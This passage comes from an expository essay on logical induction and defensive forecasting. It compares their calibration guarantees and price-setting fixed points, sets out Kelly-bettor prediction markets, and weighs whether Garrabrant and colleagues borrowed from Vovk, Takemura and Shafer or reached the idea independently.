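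We can compare the guarantees directly by giving a logical inductor the same task as a defensive forecaster. Let the sentence $b_n$ mean "bit $n$ is a 1". The market sets a price for $b_n$ on day $n$, and on the next day the deductive process lists either $b_n$ or its negation.

Dawid's Reality is allowed here. The algorithm's prices on day $n$ depend only on what the process has listed so far, so a program can compute the price of $b_n$ and list the opposite answer the next day. The process and the market can alternate this way forever.

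But a trader knows less than Skeptic. Skeptic sees each outcome before the next round, while a trader's program receives only the day's number. Its formulas can use past prices, but those prices may not reveal the latest bit. The program can try to compute past bits, but this may take too long if they depend on the market's own prices. The general theorems for late answers then apply: the average error keeps returning to zero, and it converges to zero if the average is taken only over days that are far enough apart.

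We can remove this disadvantage by letting the trader's program read the current list from the deductive process. TradingFirm can supply the list, and the rest of the proof stays the same. The accounts that test calibration in defensive forecasting are then efficient traders, so no such account can grow without limit. As the tests become finer, the prices must pass every smooth calibration test in the long run, for every sequence of bits.

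The criterion gives no rate for this, but Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does, because a copy with weight $w$ always gains less than $3/w$. Suppose that trader 100 starts with 1 on day 100 and buys a number of shares of $b_n$ equal to a tenth of its capital each day. It never loses its whole dollar, so the copy with budget 1 makes the same trades, and its weight is $2^{-101}$. Its capital stays below about $e^{71.1}$. By the strong-law bound, the outcomes can exceed the prices over its first 10,000 days by an average of at most

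$$\frac{71.1}{0.1 \times 10{,}000} + 0.1 \approx 0.171.$$

For an account in the mixture of 202 tests, the same calculation gives 0.105.

The bound gets much worse for traders further down the list. If the list is in order of length, a typical 30-bit program is about a billion places down. It joins the market after about a billion days, and the bound takes roughly another 74 billion days to fall to 0.2. The bound would improve if TradingFirm instead admitted all programs of $\ell$ bits on day $\ell$, with a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ each. A 30-bit program would then join on day 30, and the bound would reach 0.2 about 4,300 days later. But TradingFirm would have to run about a billion programs on day 30 alone.

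A defensive forecaster avoids most of this computation by choosing the tests in advance. K29's error bound also holds from the first round, and Vovk proves a similar bound for outcomes in any compact metric space. After $N$ rounds, the actual total of a test function $f$ differs from the total expected under the forecasts by at most $2c\|f\|\sqrt{N}$, where $c$ depends only on the class of test functions.

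A logical inductor is slow, but it finds patterns that no one thought to test for. If a program can compute bit $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, the prices must approach the correct answers, as they do for the $n$th digit of $\pi$. On the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but a logical inductor's prices approach the sequence itself. A defensive forecaster can do this too, but only if someone thinks to include whether $n$ is odd or even in the side information and the tests use it.

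A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to combinations of future bits, which its traders can bet on, whereas Forecaster announces only one probability at a time. If the deductive process never reveals the bits and the axioms don't mention them, the limiting prices define a probability for every finite string. Garrabrant and colleagues compare these probabilities with the universal semimeasure, an uncomputable standard for prediction from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, which favours sequences that short programs can produce. They prove that a logical inductor's limiting probability for any string is at least a fixed positive multiple of the universal semimeasure's value, but no fixed multiple of the universal semimeasure is at least as large as the limiting probability on every string.

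### From defensive forecasting to logical induction

We can also ask what defensive forecasting needs to become a logical inductor. The defensive step doesn't require Reality to reveal the outcomes. Forecaster chooses a price at which Skeptic gains nothing from that round's bet, whichever outcome occurs. Even if Reality never revealed any outcomes, Skeptic's total gain would therefore be zero or negative, whatever the outcomes were. Only Skeptic's strategy uses past outcomes, to decide how much to bet.

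Four changes then give a logical inductor:

1. Forecaster prices many sentences at once. Brouwer's theorem replaces the search for a zero, or Takemura's lemma provides a distribution over worlds.
2. Skeptic can hold shares indefinitely, so Skeptic's position has a value in each remaining world instead of a single amount of capital.
3. Skeptic's mixture includes every efficient trader.
4. Each trader gets a range of budgets that cover its worst possible losses in the remaining worlds.

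Handling many sentences takes little new theory, since defensive forecasting already had versions for many outcomes. An infinite mixture isn't new either, because Vovk and colleagues already combined tests with smaller and smaller betting fractions. The larger step is to allow bets that may never be settled. This requires a new definition of beating the forecaster and a way to limit losses before anyone knows which bets have lost.

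## Whether logical induction descends from defensive forecasting

Defensive forecasting is a precursor of logical induction in the sense that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer published the price-setting step eleven years before Garrabrant and colleagues did. Calling it a precursor can also imply that Garrabrant and colleagues got the step from them. Neither the 2016 paper on logical induction nor its 2017 version cites any work on defensive forecasting, and the remaining evidence is indirect.

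### Who had which part first

| Year | Who | What the forecasts withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Levin | One test of randomness, with a single distribution over whole sequences |
| 1998 | Foster and Vohra | Exact calibration checks, with random forecasts |
| 2004 | Kakade and Foster | Smooth calibration checks, with published forecasts |
| 2004 | Takemura | Any suitable bet on a compact set of outcomes |
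| 2005 | Vovk, Takemura and Shafer | Any continuous betting strategy on events with two outcomes |
| 2016 | Garrabrant and colleagues | Every efficient trader, including traders whose bets are never settled |

Perdomo and Recht credit Vovk, Takemura and Shafer with first proposing defensive forecasting. Vovk gives wider credit in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007), which describes the method as a combination of game-theoretic probability, Levin and Gács's idea of neutral measures, and Foster and Vohra's idea of calibration on every sequence.

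In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk calls whatever Levin's lemma produces from a given test "defensive forecasts". In that sense, defensive forecasts go back to 1976. But Levin's lemma deals with a complete test of a whole sequence, while in Vovk's game Skeptic may reveal the strategy one round at a time. Logical induction is like Vovk's game in this respect, because MarketMaker sets each day's prices against only that day's orders.

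The fixed-point inequality behind all these results is older still. Foster and Hart trace it to work by Hartman and Stampacchia in 1966. Unlike the earlier work in the table, the 2005 paper gives the complete procedure for turning a continuous betting strategy into a forecasting method, round by round. A logical inductor uses the same procedure with a much larger collection of bettors.

### What Garrabrant and colleagues cite

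In the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues name several of their sources. They call the Dutch-book arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and others "a key inspiration" for the criterion. They also credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty has to consider computational complexity. They describe their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach because it draws on a huge list of programs and gives more influence to those that do well.

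Of the earlier researchers in the table, Garrabrant and colleagues cite only Levin. They cite his 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin for the universal semimeasure, but not his 1976 lemma. They prove several theorems about calibration without citing Dawid or Foster and Vohra, and trace the idea of calibration back to Pascal.

The omission is most noticeable where they discuss continuity. They pick out three ideas that they believe make their framework succeed:

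- It combines Solomonoff's way of using many programs with Gaifman's probabilities for logical sentences.
- Its traders can correct the market's prices without making predictions of their own.
- Its traders' orders vary continuously with the prices, so suitable prices always exist.

The third idea is the central assumption of the 2005 paper. Garrabrant and colleagues also argue that something like continuity is necessary, using the logical form of Dawid's counterexample. If they had known the literature on defensive forecasting, they would have had good reason to cite it here. They didn't cite it, which is some evidence that they didn't know it.

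It is weak evidence, though. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their survey of related work covers "only a small sample" of the literature. The 2017 version has a shorter bibliography, with 53 references, and omits a 2012 paper on prediction markets that they had previously said their method closely resembled. They certainly knew that paper, so a work's absence from the 2017 list is little evidence that they had not read it.

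### The prediction market of 2012

The 2012 paper is *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it uses similar mechanisms to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. They describe their own results as extending that idea to every sentence in a formal language.

A Kelly bettor chooses the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, calculated from the bettor's own probability for the event. Suppose that a bettor has wealth $w$ and believes that the probability is $b$, while the price is $p$. The best bet is then to buy

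$$\frac{w(b-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

tickets, or to sell if this number is negative. If the event happens, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by $b/p$. Otherwise it is multiplied by $(1-b)/(1-p)$.

The bettors trade with one another, so the market needs a price at which purchases equal sales. Setting the sum of all the orders to zero gives

$$p = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The price is therefore the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

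In the earlier example of competing with experts, two experts gave rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If they are Kelly bettors who start with 1 each, the price is 0.7, and the first bettor buys about 0.95 tickets from the second. If it rains, the first has 1.286 and the second has 0.714. If they then state the same beliefs the next day, the price will be 0.757, because the bettor who was closer to the truth has more weight. These changes in wealth follow Bayes' rule, where each bettor is a hypothesis and their share of the total wealth is its probability.

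Such a market does nearly as well as its best bettor. After many rounds, a bettor's wealth is the starting amount multiplied, for every round, by the probability that the bettor gave to the actual outcome and divided by the probability that the market gave to it. No bettor can own more than the total wealth $W$. If we score forecasts by the logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), the market's total loss therefore exceeds that of a bettor who started with $w$ by at most

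$$\ln\frac{W}{w}.$$

With 100 bettors of equal wealth the excess is never more than 4.6, however long the market runs.

This market contains a simple case of the defensive step. Suppose a single Skeptic placed all the bettors' orders. The total stake would be a continuous function of the price and would be zero at the weighted average, so a defensive forecaster would announce that average. The forecaster would not need to search for this price, because Kelly bettors' orders have a known form that gives a formula for it.

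The differences from defensive forecasting come from who is betting. A Kelly bettor bets according to its own probability, whereas the accounts that test calibration in defensive forecasting respond only to the price and to past errors at similar prices. A Skeptic made up of these accounts may buy at every price. No price then balances the market, but Forecaster can still announce 1 without risking a loss. Forecaster takes the other side of every bet, while the Kelly bettors only bet against each other.

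The connection to logical induction is weaker. Its traders can bet on a relation between two sentences without having a probability for either. Their bets can also stay open indefinitely. Kelly's rule then doesn't clearly determine how much to bet, because it depends on the bettor's current wealth, and a trader with open bets has a different amount of wealth in each world not yet ruled out.

The 2012 paper shows that the authors could have reached logical induction without Vovk's work. They knew of a learning algorithm built as a market, with prices that balance the orders. If the market allows arbitrary continuous orders on many sentences, the formula for the price no longer applies, and finding the prices becomes a fixed-point problem.

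### The authors' earlier papers

All five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Earlier papers by them and their collaborators mostly start from problems in logic. In 2012 Demski proposed a way to assign probabilities to sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they use his framework. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined another distribution over sentences with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that year that no program can approximate it.

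Sawin and Demski showed that a computable method can't have limiting probabilities that satisfy even a weak form of coherence, avoid certainty about anything unproven, and also approach certainty in a true generalisation as its instances are confirmed. Logical inductors have the first two properties but not the third.

Three papers from 2016 came shortly before the criterion:

- *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Nate Soares, proposes a weaker form of coherence for reasoners who haven't yet worked out all the consequences of what they know.
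- *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and others, is an attempt to define what it means to learn statistical patterns among sentences, such as the frequency of 7s among late digits of $\pi$.
- The paper on unbounded delays, which introduced the EvOp algorithm, is a second attempt at the same problem.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm for only two of them: a program can compute it, and no efficient bettor can run a Dutch book against it. They prove that ten more follow, including calibration, coherence in the limit and trust in one's own future beliefs. This approach starts from Hacking's and Eells's calls for a weaker ban on Dutch books and doesn't need a theory of forecasting games.

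The paper on delays complicates this account. It belongs to online learning, the study of predictions made one after another with no assumptions about the data, as does much of the work on calibration and defensive forecasting. At least three of the five authors had therefore worked close to that literature a few months before they published the criterion. They could have met the idea there, though nothing in the two papers on logical induction indicates that they did.

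### How surprising a second discovery would be

The most specific resemblance between the two constructions is the map whose fixed points give the prices. Both "Defensive forecasting for linear protocols" and "Logical Induction" add the number of shares ordered to the price. This operation is odd enough that its appearance in both might suggest borrowing.

But economists have long used maps of this kind. A standard proof that a market has equilibrium prices uses a map that raises the price of any good for which demand exceeds supply, and then applies a fixed-point theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their prices as equilibrium prices, so this proof would have been a natural model for theirs. By then, researchers had also reached results like the defensive forecasting theorem in several other fields, including variational inequalities in 1966 and algorithmic randomness in 1976.

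Independent discovery therefore seems more likely than borrowing. The citations can't rule out a less direct influence, such as a conversation or a paper read years before.

### Later work that connects the two

Garrabrant and colleagues noticed that their method doesn't depend on logic. The basic sentences could be bits of a webcam image, in which case a logical inductor would learn to predict the video. If some sentences described the video and others described arithmetic, one market would learn about both. They left this idea to later papers.

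An appendix to Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) generalises logical inductors to the prediction of sequences, and notes that earlier work had investigated similar ideas under the name "defensive forecasting". The 2016 paper thanks Kosoy for comments, so someone in contact with its authors knew of the connection by 2017. This doesn't show whether the authors knew of it when they devised their algorithm.

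In Kosoy's version, a forecaster announces a probability distribution over all infinite sequences of future observations, and gamblers bet against it. The forecaster dominates a gambler if the gambler can't make an infinite profit with a finite budget. Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of gamblers (one that can be written as a list), some forecaster dominates them all. The observations may be random, while in logical induction the sequence of proven sentences comes from a fixed computation.

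Kosoy contrasts this with defensive forecasting, in which the forecast is a single probability for the next binary observation. The contrast is accurate for the 2005 paper but overstated for the literature as a whole. Vovk had already extended the method to outcomes in any compact metric space, and Levin's lemma gives a distribution over infinite sequences. But neither has a forecaster who revises such a distribution as observations arrive while an unlimited list of gamblers keeps bets open on the distant future. When the forecast is a distribution over whole sequences, a gambler can bet today on the observation in round 1,000, so *Forecasting using incomplete models* has to deal with unsettled bets, as logical induction does.

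A commenter on Xu's 2021 popular introduction, *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction*, suggests crediting defensive forecasting as a "historical precursor", but gives no reasons and makes no claim about what Garrabrant and colleagues had read. Xu names the method after Garrabrant by analogy with Solomonoff induction, and contrasts Solomonoff's uncomputable algorithm with Garrabrant's computable one. The commenter calls this contrast misleading, because limiting the complexity of the programs makes Solomonoff's method computable, and removing the limit on the traders makes Garrabrant's uncomputable.
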